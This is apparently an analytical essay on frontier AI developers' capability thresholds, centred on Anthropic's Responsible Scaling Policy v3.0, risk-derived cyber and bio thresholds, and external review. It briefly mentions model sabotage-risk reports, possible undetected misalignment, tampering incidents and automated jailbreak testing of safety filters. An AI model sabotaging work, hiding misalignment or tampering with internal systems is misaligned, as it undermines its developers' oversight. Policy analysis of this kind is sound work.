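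An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks, but left the exact threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category. Two months later, in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos would also have met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for these abilities. Anthropic still tested for them and was free to restrict the model, but its policy did not commit it to do so because of the result.

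OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same kind of harm, and a common minimum at that level looks feasible. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at either of the other companies. When thresholds differ in this way, a company with a weaker or vaguer one can release models sooner while claiming a safety commitment much like its competitors', which puts pressure on them to match it.

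### Working backwards from a tolerable harm

If companies had to start from the harm and show how they derived the threshold from it, readers could at least see where they disagreed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argued for this approach in 2024. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, such as a cap on how far an AI model may raise the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. Next it builds a risk model of the ways the AI model's abilities could lead to that damage. It then uses the risk model to estimate the capability threshold, which is the ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

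Koessler and her co-authors hope that writing down its tolerable risk in advance would make a company less prone to motivated reasoning, much as fixing a test score beforehand would. The company could also spend its safety budget more consistently across different dangers. And it would not have to commit too early to a particular safeguard, because it could use any measure that kept the risk below the limit.

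Other industries have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation has two limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In industries that use this kind of scheme, an operator whose risk lies between the two limits generally has to reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This makes the change in duties at a limit less sudden, because the operator has to keep considering improvements until the risk reaches the lower limit. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed supported an upper limit for AI (1.25), a lower one (0.91) and the rule for the space between (0.90), but were neutral when asked directly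 whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold (0.02).

Many companies in these industries estimate the risk of a project, compare the estimate with the limit, and add safety measures until the estimate passes. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung advise against letting AI companies make decisions this way for now. Estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable, partly because people can use one general-purpose model in so many good and bad ways. A strict limit would also give a company a reason to produce artificially low estimates. And whoever sets the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty, none of which are technical questions.

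Their compromise is to use risk estimates mainly to set the capability threshold, and to base decisions about particular models mainly on that threshold. Even in setting the threshold, risk should be one consideration among several. Testers can check whether a model completed a break-in more easily than anyone can check whether it raised the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.01 per cent. Basing the release decision on capability therefore protects it from a convenient last-minute risk estimate. But the company will already have used an unreliable risk estimate to help decide where to put the threshold.

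Meta describes a procedure like this in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, develops scenarios that could lead to them, and identifies the abilities that would make each scenario possible. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a scenario. This gives Meta a reason to look at one ability instead of another, but someone still has to judge how much of a contribution is substantial.

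### Attempts, success and damage

Anterola and colleagues attempted the derivation with numbers. They divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and estimate three quantities for each one: *N*, the number of attempts in a year, *P*, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h*, the harm from each success. Expected harm on a pathway is *N* × *P* × *h*. They calculate this with the model and without it, take the difference, and add up the differences across all pathways. Finally they multiply by *s*, which reflects how the developer releases the model:

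extra expected harm = *s* × Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀).

The subscript 1 means with the model, and 0 means without it. They set *s* at 1 when anyone can use the model through a public interface. *s* is lower if the developer serves only vetted customers, and can be higher if the developer publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

One pathway with invented numbers shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose a new model would lead criminals to make 1,000 extra attempts a year to break into medium-sized companies, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The model has no effect on the attempts criminals would have made anyway. A regulator will tolerate $200 million of extra expected harm a year. If every extra attempt succeeded, the harm would be $2 billion, so the success rate can be at most 10 per cent. If a test could measure that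 rate perfectly, the evaluation threshold would be 10 per cent.

| Change to the example (all numbers invented) | Success rate at which the model reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| No change | 10% |
| Harm per success doubles to $4 million | 5% |
| Extra attempts double to 2,000 | 5% |
| Tolerated harm doubles to $400 million | 20% |
| Developer publishes the weights (*s* = 2) | 5% |
| Developer serves only vetted customers (*s* = 0.1) | 100% |

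Doubling one input halves or doubles the threshold. Restricting the model to vetted customers removes the limit in practice, because even a model that succeeded every time would cause no more than the tolerated $200 million in damage. So no single threshold can be right for every kind of release.

Real inputs are uncertain by much more than a factor of two. Anterola and colleagues begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, or from a fifth of the estimate to twice the estimate. If the harm per success in the invented example were equally uncertain, the threshold could lie anywhere between 5 and 50 per cent.

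In their own calculation, they divide the $500 billion among ten pathways and estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of expected harm a year. Their benchmark is $1 billion, a figure in California's law on frontier AI, where it refers to damage from a single incident rather than a yearly total. To bring the model below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. They present most of these inputs as illustrative guesses of their own and warn against using them for release decisions. The only result they regard as robust is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year, which holds even at the bottom of the range for cybercrime.

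The harm estimated for ransomware against large businesses depends heavily on guesses. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without the model, half of them successful, at $4 million each. The model adds 5,000 attempts, which are assumed to succeed 60 per cent of the time because Mythos completed the simulated attack six times out of ten. The extra harm is $12 billion. But when the paper estimates the same success rate by multiplying the chances of passing each stage of an attack, it gets 8.4 per cent, which would reduce the extra harm to about $1.7 billion. The paper acknowledges this conflict but doesn't resolve it. It also applies the 60 per cent only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and had the same success rate, the general formula would give $32 billion in extra harm.

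The threshold they finally propose would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed compute budget. They argue that the first success marks a real change in ability, because no model could do this before 2026, and that the difference between never and sometimes is harder to dispute than a figure like 5 per cent. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos would have crossed this line. It is a sensible line for the reasons Schelling gave, but it does not follow from their harm estimates. By those estimates, a publicly available model that never completed the attack would still cause about $50 billion of extra harm, fifty times the benchmark, mostly through phishing and other common crimes. Either the threshold should be far lower, or the estimates for common crime are much too high. The estimates may well be too high, since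 they leave out everything that defenders could do with the same model.

### Where the numbers run out

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they could not yet set a threshold. They split an attack into six stages: choosing an agent and a plan, obtaining the agent, enhancing it, formulating it as a weapon, delivering it and evading controls. An attacker must complete all six, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If planning succeeds half the time and the other five stages together succeed 1 per cent of the time, the whole attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of success. A model that made planning certain to succeed could raise this only to 1 per cent. Models already do very well on questions about planning, so the added risk depends on how much they help with the laboratory work and delivery, which testers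 have measured least.

Even the structure of the risk calculation is open to dispute. An attacker may have several ways to obtain or deliver an agent, and needs only one to work. If three independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. A model that counts only one route would therefore put the risk at little more than a third of its real level.

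The larger obstacle is that there is almost no historical data. Researchers can check an estimate of cybercrime against breach reports and correct it. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that any figures for attempts, success rates and casualties are hypothetical. Experts can supply probabilities, but there have been too few attacks to test them against. Experiments fill only part of the gap. RAND, a research organisation, compared teams that planned an attack using a language model and the internet with teams that had only the internet, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. But it judged each plan as a whole, so it gave no estimate for any one stage. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more of the task, but they stop at laboratory work and outsiders cannot repeat them.

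All three companies describe their lower biological threshold in similar terms, as a model that helps people with limited expertise or resources to cause severe harm, but this agreement is of limited use. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, if one took the wording of its higher threshold "at face value", many models already gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. It thought this literal reading missed the risk it cared about, and said it would probably revise the text. Anterola and colleagues therefore specify what a measured threshold would need. A model would cross it if simulations, based on expert estimates for each stage, estimated that it multiplied an attacker's chance of success by more than a ratio fixed in advance, and if the gain came mainly from obtaining, formulating or delivering the agent. Their example ratio is a doubling, which they take from Anthropic's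 trials and do not derive from a number of deaths.

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a minimum that the three companies have already accepted in their own policies. They do not try to estimate harm, because nothing comparable has happened before. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, sustained for a year. OpenAI's is a fivefold acceleration for "several months". Google DeepMind's is progress that accelerates "substantially" from historical rates. Doubling the rate for a year yields one extra year of progress. Going five times as fast for *m* months yields (5 − 1) × *m*/12 extra years, which equals one when *m* is 3. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold of progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. The Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds match only if "several" means three months,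 whereas the critic of OpenAI's threshold assumed six.

One measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The scores of earlier Anthropic models rose by about 16 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the trend. That rate is more than double the trend but well short of five times it. Over four and a half months, it produced only about 0.6 years of extra progress, and Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation could plausibly have caused the change.

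The proposal guards against the drift that worries supporters of early thresholds by requiring that the trend come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If developers kept recalculating the trend, each acceleration would raise the baseline for the next, and progress could speed up enormously without ever breaking the trend. However, a fixed baseline will look more dated every year. The proposal also puts a number on a threshold the companies had already set, but it gives developers no information about how much harm a fivefold acceleration would do.

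### Who decides how much harm is tolerable

Experts who want thresholds to be justified disagree about what would justify them. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that thresholds should be justified scored 1.42, but support was lower for particular methods. Basing capability thresholds on threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to harm, scored 1.05. Studies of human uplift scored 0.61, and deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, as Koessler and her co-authors recommend, scored 0.54. Participants from private companies were neutral on the last proposal (−0.08), while the others supported it (0.70).

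Participants were no more decided about where the tolerable level of risk should come from. Expert opinion, limits in other industries and cost-benefit analysis each scored about 0.6. Inferring it from the risks that people accept in everyday life, such as driving, scored −0.02. Automatically barring the release of a system that exceeds a risk threshold scored exactly 0.00, mainly because participants distrusted the estimates. They were much surer about who should not set thresholds alone. Companies scored −1.43 as the sole decision-maker and governments −0.42, whereas panels of different stakeholders scored 1.08. A separate public consultation drew 45 people, one of whom objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

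These results are from 2024, and the questionnaire may have encouraged support for thresholds because it had no direct question about whether they were a good idea. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the case for deriving thresholds from risk. Despite these possible biases, the survey found only lukewarm support for deriving thresholds that way.

The hesitation is reasonable, because a derivation depends on both an estimate of harm and a choice about how much harm to tolerate. In the invented example, doubling the tolerated harm or halving the estimated damage from each break-in raises the threshold from 10 to 20 per cent. Insurers' records could show whether the lower estimate of damage was right, but not whether $400 million is an acceptable loss to impose on other people. The figure of one death in 10,000 plant-years was likewise a choice by regulators, not an empirical finding. California's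 law counts a risk as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths in a single incident, while the companies' biological thresholds concern attacks on a far larger scale, so even a perfect risk model would give the two standards different thresholds.

Deriving a threshold from risk moves the arbitrary choices into the inputs and the tolerated level of harm. This helps with cyber attacks, because better data can correct many of the inputs and a developer can update an old threshold without starting again. It helps little with biological weapons until someone finds a way to check the experts' estimates. In both cases readers can see which assumption they reject, which they cannot do when given only a figure of 1 in 20. But a developer under pressure could also be slightly optimistic about each assumption. In the invented example, halving the extra attempts, the damage per success and the exposure would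 raise the threshold from 10 to 80 per cent, although each change alone is small compared with the uncertainty in the real estimates.

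## The case that binding thresholds distort a developer's judgement

A developer whose model has crossed a threshold can wait, or it can break its promise and accept the penalty. But it may find it easier to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. Most capability thresholds are described in words, and results close to them are ambiguous, so even honest assessors can usually find reasons for that conclusion. Some people therefore think that binding thresholds make a developer worse at judging risk. Anthropic largely adopted this view in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped the implied promise to halt if its safeguards fell short.

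Karnofsky, who had helped devise if-then commitments, wrote the most detailed defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). It gives his own views rather than Anthropic's. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, began pushing for a rewrite the next month, and then led it. He has an obvious interest in defending his work, but he also criticises a design he had promoted and describes pressures that outsiders could not have seen.

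### When a finding is expensive

By 2025 the most demanding thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Karnofsky writes that declaring either threshold crossed could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked these abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable rulings, so his account does not show that the pressure led to a wrong one.

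An invented example shows how the pressure could work on an assessor who cares about both safety and the company. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that going ahead would do 100 units of harm if it has. The expected harm is 30. If a declaration costs the company 10, for better filters and more testing, the assessor will make it. If it costs 60, because development has to stop, the assessor will be inclined to look for reasons not to. With *p* for the probability of a crossing, *D* for the harm and *C* for the cost of declaring it, such an assessor declares only when

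*p* > *C*/*D*.

When the cost of halting rises from 10 to 60, the probability that the assessor requires before finding that the model has crossed the threshold rises from 10 to 60 per cent. This makes the threshold much more lenient in practice, although the policy's wording has not changed. The cost is a good reason to hesitate before halting, but it has no bearing on what the model can do. A binding rule lets the cost influence the factual finding because the finding decides whether the company halts.

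Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic made a ruling that such influence could easily have affected. A model then crossed the lower of two AI research thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise reduced the pressure on the assessors, because the company would do much of the work that a crossing required whatever they decided.

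### Safeguards out of reach

Karnofsky also objects that Anthropic could not have met the requirements attached to its higher thresholds. The company had never fully defined them, but people generally took them to include protecting a model's weights from state-backed hackers. In early 2026 its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He cites a RAND study of weight security, according to which the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible". But Anthropic now recommends roughly level 4 for its most dangerous threshold, and the quotation does not show that this level was impossible.

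Karnofsky argues that a distant target motivates people less than one they can just reach. He says he runs five kilometres faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to set a world record. An earlier goal, making models resist jailbreaks that seek weapons advice, was hard but possible, and he credits the policy with getting many departments to work on it. When staff turned to the higher levels, they could either attempt long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

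But a safeguard may be necessary even if nobody can build it yet, and a supporter of thresholds would say that a developer should stop in that case. Karnofsky's answer assumes that if one developer stopped, its rivals would carry on and the world would be little safer. Without that assumption, the lack of adequate safeguards is a reason to delay the model rather than relax the requirement.

### Following the letter of a rule

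Karnofsky also warns of "goodharting", named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose. His own example involves misplaced effort more than evasion. To meet its security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few controls, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a large file of model weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

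The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy required a full round of tests at least every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and the company extended the interval to six months in October 2024. Its review of the first year recorded one round that missed the deadline by three days because staff had taken the time to improve their elicitation, which produced better results.

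In the same October 2024 revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Instead, it would have to use the best evidence available at the time to argue that a model was still well short of a capability threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. So Anthropic had already given up evaluation thresholds in the strict sense sixteen months before version 3.0, the 2026 revision that loosened the promise attached to its capability thresholds.

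### The grey zone

The original scheme for if-then commitments assumed that when a developer reached a dangerous level, it could tell its staff, its board and the authorities, and they would take notice. Karnofsky now thinks this overestimated how much evaluations would reveal. He describes a grey zone in which a developer can no longer make a good case that risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high.

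Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would call a risk low if the yearly chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 10,000, and that governments would act if someone showed it to be above 1 in 100. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50, the developer cannot honestly claim that the risk is low or that it is high until better tests narrow the range.

Karnofsky's real example is the risk that a model helps a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic activated its third safety level in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that this risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

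Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to expect a single "risk line" that would both protect the public and alarm it. To protect the public, a developer has to act as soon as it cannot rule the danger out, but it may take years longer to demonstrate the danger, as it must to alarm governments. He expects a developer that halts at the earlier point to "look deluded and over-alarmist", while others carry on and find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is usually the most credible party to offer a draw, so a developer that falls behind may also lose influence over regulation.

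This objection is strong against using a threshold as an alarm but weaker against using it as a limit. A limit shifts the burden of proof when the evidence is ambiguous, as it always is in the grey zone. A developer could halt there, whether or not anyone follows, because it would rather lose money than impose a risk it cannot rule out. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone can define them in advance.

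### What version 3.0 changed

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the new policy with the old one in detail. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. The main changes were these:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | Anthropic implies that it will pause if it cannot keep risk acceptable | No general promise to pause; Anthropic promises delay only in certain cases that depend on its competitors |
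| Safeguards | Anthropic presents them all as its own commitments, with an escape clause | Anthropic commits itself to a modest set and recommends a stricter set to the whole industry |
| Protection of weights from state-backed theft | People understand the higher safety levels to require it | Anthropic recommends it to the industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating AI development | One threshold: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
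| Reporting | Reports on whether a model crosses a threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard | Risk Reports every three to six months on the overall level of risk |
| Future safeguards | Safety levels up to two steps beyond current models | A public Roadmap of goals that Anthropic may revise |

Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. It still commits to maintaining its third safety level for models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. But under version 3.0, reaching the AI research threshold obliges it mainly to pursue its Roadmap goals and report on them. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level if a model crossed even the lower research threshold. Version 3.0 only recommends a similar "strong argument".

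Anthropic made four more revisions by July 2026, two of which changed the AI research threshold. In version 3.1, it explained that it meant a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In its example, better algorithms and more computation together raise effective compute ninefold in a normal year, so doubling the rate would raise it 81-fold (9 × 9). In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown from other causes. A company would also meet the threshold if it could replace all its researchers with models at a competitive cost. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both clarifications ruled out readings under which Anthropic would have met the threshold sooner. Production pressure would favour such changes, though the company gave reasons for each.

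A Risk Report must cover every model Anthropic has released, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In each report, the company must estimate the residual risk from each threat, state whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must also acknowledge significant risks from its own models even if competitors' models add as much risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. Since version 3.2 of the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, has also been able to request a review.

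A risk report can include judgements that a ruling of "crossed" or "not crossed" would leave out. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic based its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims, held with varying confidence. It thought its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. If they did, it thought it only "somewhat likely" that it could mitigate the catastrophic harm. A reader can accept the first claim, doubt the second and see how the doubt affects the conclusion.

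### How the Roadmap has fared

The Roadmap is meant to keep the pressure of a public commitment without the threat of a halt. Karnofsky thinks that embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews are enough to get most things done. Anthropic had completed or retired five of its February goals by October 2026, according to its *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic did |
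|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two; later postponed the first stage of one from 15 May to 30 September |
| Study how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished the study in March and set no further goal |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Published them, then set two new policy goals in October |
| Systematically check training and behaviour against the principles it publishes for its models | 1 October 2026 | Did part of the work and retired the goal on 19 October |
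| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Finished in October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal is the best evidence for Karnofsky's approach. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with people who had been competing for rewards to break the company's biological weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took a day or two, while the people had weeks or months. Anthropic had described this comparison in February, before it had results, so the goal worked much like an evaluation threshold, except that missing it would not have stopped anything.

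The outcome of the checks on training and behaviour was less clear. Anthropic reviewed a sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing processes had missed, and stopped routine reviews. That is a sensible reason to drop a procedure. But it conceded that it had not tested its arguments about alignment as extensively as it had intended, and it retired the goal without a full replacement. It had promised to try not to weaken a goal simply because it could not meet it. Outsiders can see from the published log what changed, but would find it hard to tell whether the change reflected something the company had learned or a failure to do what it had planned.

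One postponement supports Karnofsky's view that the strictest security was unachievable. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated computer networks were feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had put little of that effort into physical security.

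### Broken promises and lost trust

A commenter on Karnofsky's post accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise. The commenter recalls more than a dozen conversations in which employees said that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to its thresholds. Karnofsky had already written in the post that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) encouraged that impression by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

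Karnofsky and the commenter agree that the safeguards were not feasible. The commenter had repeatedly told employees that no company could protect its weights from state hackers in time, and says they dismissed the warning. Karnofsky thinks the impossible requirement was a design flaw that Anthropic was right to correct, while the commenter complains that Anthropic employees used it to reassure critics for years. The loss of trust also matters in practice, because people who expect the company to change its next promise will penalise it less for doing so.

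Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could keep every commitment in the new policy and still have almost no meaningful limit on which models it releases. He observes that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. He sympathises with a company that does not know where all its red lines should be, but thinks it a bad sign if it cannot name any. He considers the most important provisions to be the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the requirement that senior people and the board approve major advances. He expects Anthropic mostly to do what it believes is right, which the policy would neither prevent nor require.

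Williams and Freund had a similar reaction at first but became more positive. They describe three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use its escape clause, which would give it a reason to understate its contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its models. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and because no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way.

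They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would cause the same reaction. They also fear that some of the eleven other companies with frameworks will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. They wish Anthropic had promised more of what it could control, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. And if no company can reasonably act alone, they argue, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

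### Change the threshold or the assessor

All three options that Williams and Freund consider leave Anthropic to judge its own models. If the problem is that the company's assessors feel pressure not to declare a crossing, the obvious remedy is to have someone else decide. In the invented example, an assessor who loses nothing by declaring a crossing has no reason to demand a 60 per cent probability. Williams and Freund come close to this objection when they say that under the new policy Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

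Karnofsky wants outside review but calls it high-stakes and experimental. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and if they published an unreasonable verdict, the company could hardly rebut it without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them, and he expects government agencies to be reluctant to judge individual companies. These are reasons to build up review gradually, but they do not show that an assessor inside the company is more reliable. Williams and Freund suggest that a firm commitment to outside review would encourage suitable organisations to form.

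Even a perfect outside assessor would solve only part of Karnofsky's problem. In the example, the assessor would declare the crossing, and the company would then face a cost of 60 to prevent an expected harm of 30. It would have a strong motive to rewrite the policy and, on those figures, a reasonable argument for doing so. Under Version 3.0, by contrast, the company loses little by declaring a crossing honestly, but the declaration alone prevents none of the harm. A policy could combine an outside ruling with a consequence the company can bear, such as restricting a model to fewer users until better safeguards are ready. This would remove much of the pressure on the ruling while ensuring that it led to some action.

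### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If Karnofsky is right, we would expect Anthropic to admit more risk now that less depends on the admission. Early signs suggest that it does. In August, Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) described the company's disclosure that its filters against biological weapons advice had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. It raised its rating of another risk from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

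*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November amendment to Anthropic's prospectus in which the company said that it had met its AI research threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. In February the company had relied on a judgement it called subjective to conclude that it was below a less demanding research threshold. In November it declared the harder one met, although it could have waited for firmer evidence.

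Karnofsky's argument predicts this, but the models had also improved in the meantime, and companies that sell shares have legal reasons not to understate risks to investors. The declaration may also have little effect. Under version 3.4, outside review is compulsory only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its finding on models it had not yet built.

Anthropic could test for this distortion more cleanly by reapplying its old thresholds. Nothing now depends on whether Opus 4.6 or its successors crossed them, so the company, or preferably an outsider with the same evidence, could judge the models again. Finding crossings that were missed the first time would show that the pressure Karnofsky felt had affected the results. If the conclusions stayed the same, the distortion would look smaller, and the case for removing the promise would look weaker.

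Outside reviews can also show whether the company understates risk in its own reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, which is modest evidence in the company's favour.

It is harder to tell whether the reports change what Anthropic does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the delay of its Mythos model as one of several costly steps it took for safety. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps were expensive, but thinks other considerations compelled the company to act in several cases. To credit the new policy, an outsider would need to see Anthropic delay a release, or limit a model's use, because of something it found while preparing a Risk Report. The policy requires Anthropic to explain its decisions to go ahead, so the reports should eventually contain any such cases.

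## The case that developers should not control their own thresholds

Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether its report on the risk is adequate, and whether to change its policy. Other developers have much the same powers. The fourth group of critics objects to this arrangement more than to any particular threshold. They argue that if a developer can interpret, waive or rewrite its own limits, outsiders can learn from those limits what it currently intends, but it has committed to very little.

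Five researchers associated with the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Tech Policy Press in June 2025 that developers should not control their own thresholds. Their main example was Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which had crossed Google's early-warning threshold for cyber attacks. They welcomed Google's disclosure and its faster work on safeguards, but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do about it. They pointed out that food and medicine manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check the results. They rejected industry bodies for this role because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

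### Cheaper than breaking a promise

The argument applies even if developers are honest. In an earlier invented example, releasing a model would do 25 units of harm and openly breaking a promise would do the developer another 20, so it waited until the harm from waiting exceeded 45. In that example, the developer could release the model only by openly breaking its promise. In practice it has several other ways, and each would probably lead to fewer resignations and less loss of trust.

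| How the developer gets to release the model | Penalty (invented) | Cost of waiting at which it gives in |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks its promise openly | 20 | 45 |
| It amends the policy | 8 | 33 |
| It invokes a clause about competitors | 5 | 30 |
| It rules that the model is below the threshold | 1 | 26 |

A developer that took the cheapest route would give in at 26, so its promise would have added only 1 to the pressure it could withstand. If *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the penalties for the different routes, the developer waits as long as

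*W* < *H* + min(*P*₁, *P*₂, …).

If an outsider ruled on whether the model had crossed the threshold, the breaking point would rise to 30, because the developer would have to invoke the clause about competitors instead. But multiplying the penalty for an open breach by ten would not change the breaking point, because the developer would never breach openly.

Someone still has to hold these powers, because thresholds described in words need interpretation, tests go out of date, and rivals' behaviour affects how much good a halt would do. Critics argue that the powers should not belong to whoever gains from a release.

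### Who rules on a crossing

Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and acknowledges that they may have very different ideas of what counts as one. It thinks the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. Anthropic therefore largely agrees with the critics about who should decide, although it still makes these decisions for itself.

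Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed can require a lot of judgement, as Anthropic's AI research threshold shows. To find that the rate of progress has doubled, Anthropic has to compare it with the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI. Suppose that a general index of ability rises by 30 points in a year, and had never risen by more than 15 a year before AI began to help. The rate has doubled if Anthropic thinks the index would have risen by 15 points this year without that help, but not if it thinks 16. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI's help, so an outsider who disputed Anthropic's estimate could only offer another estimate.

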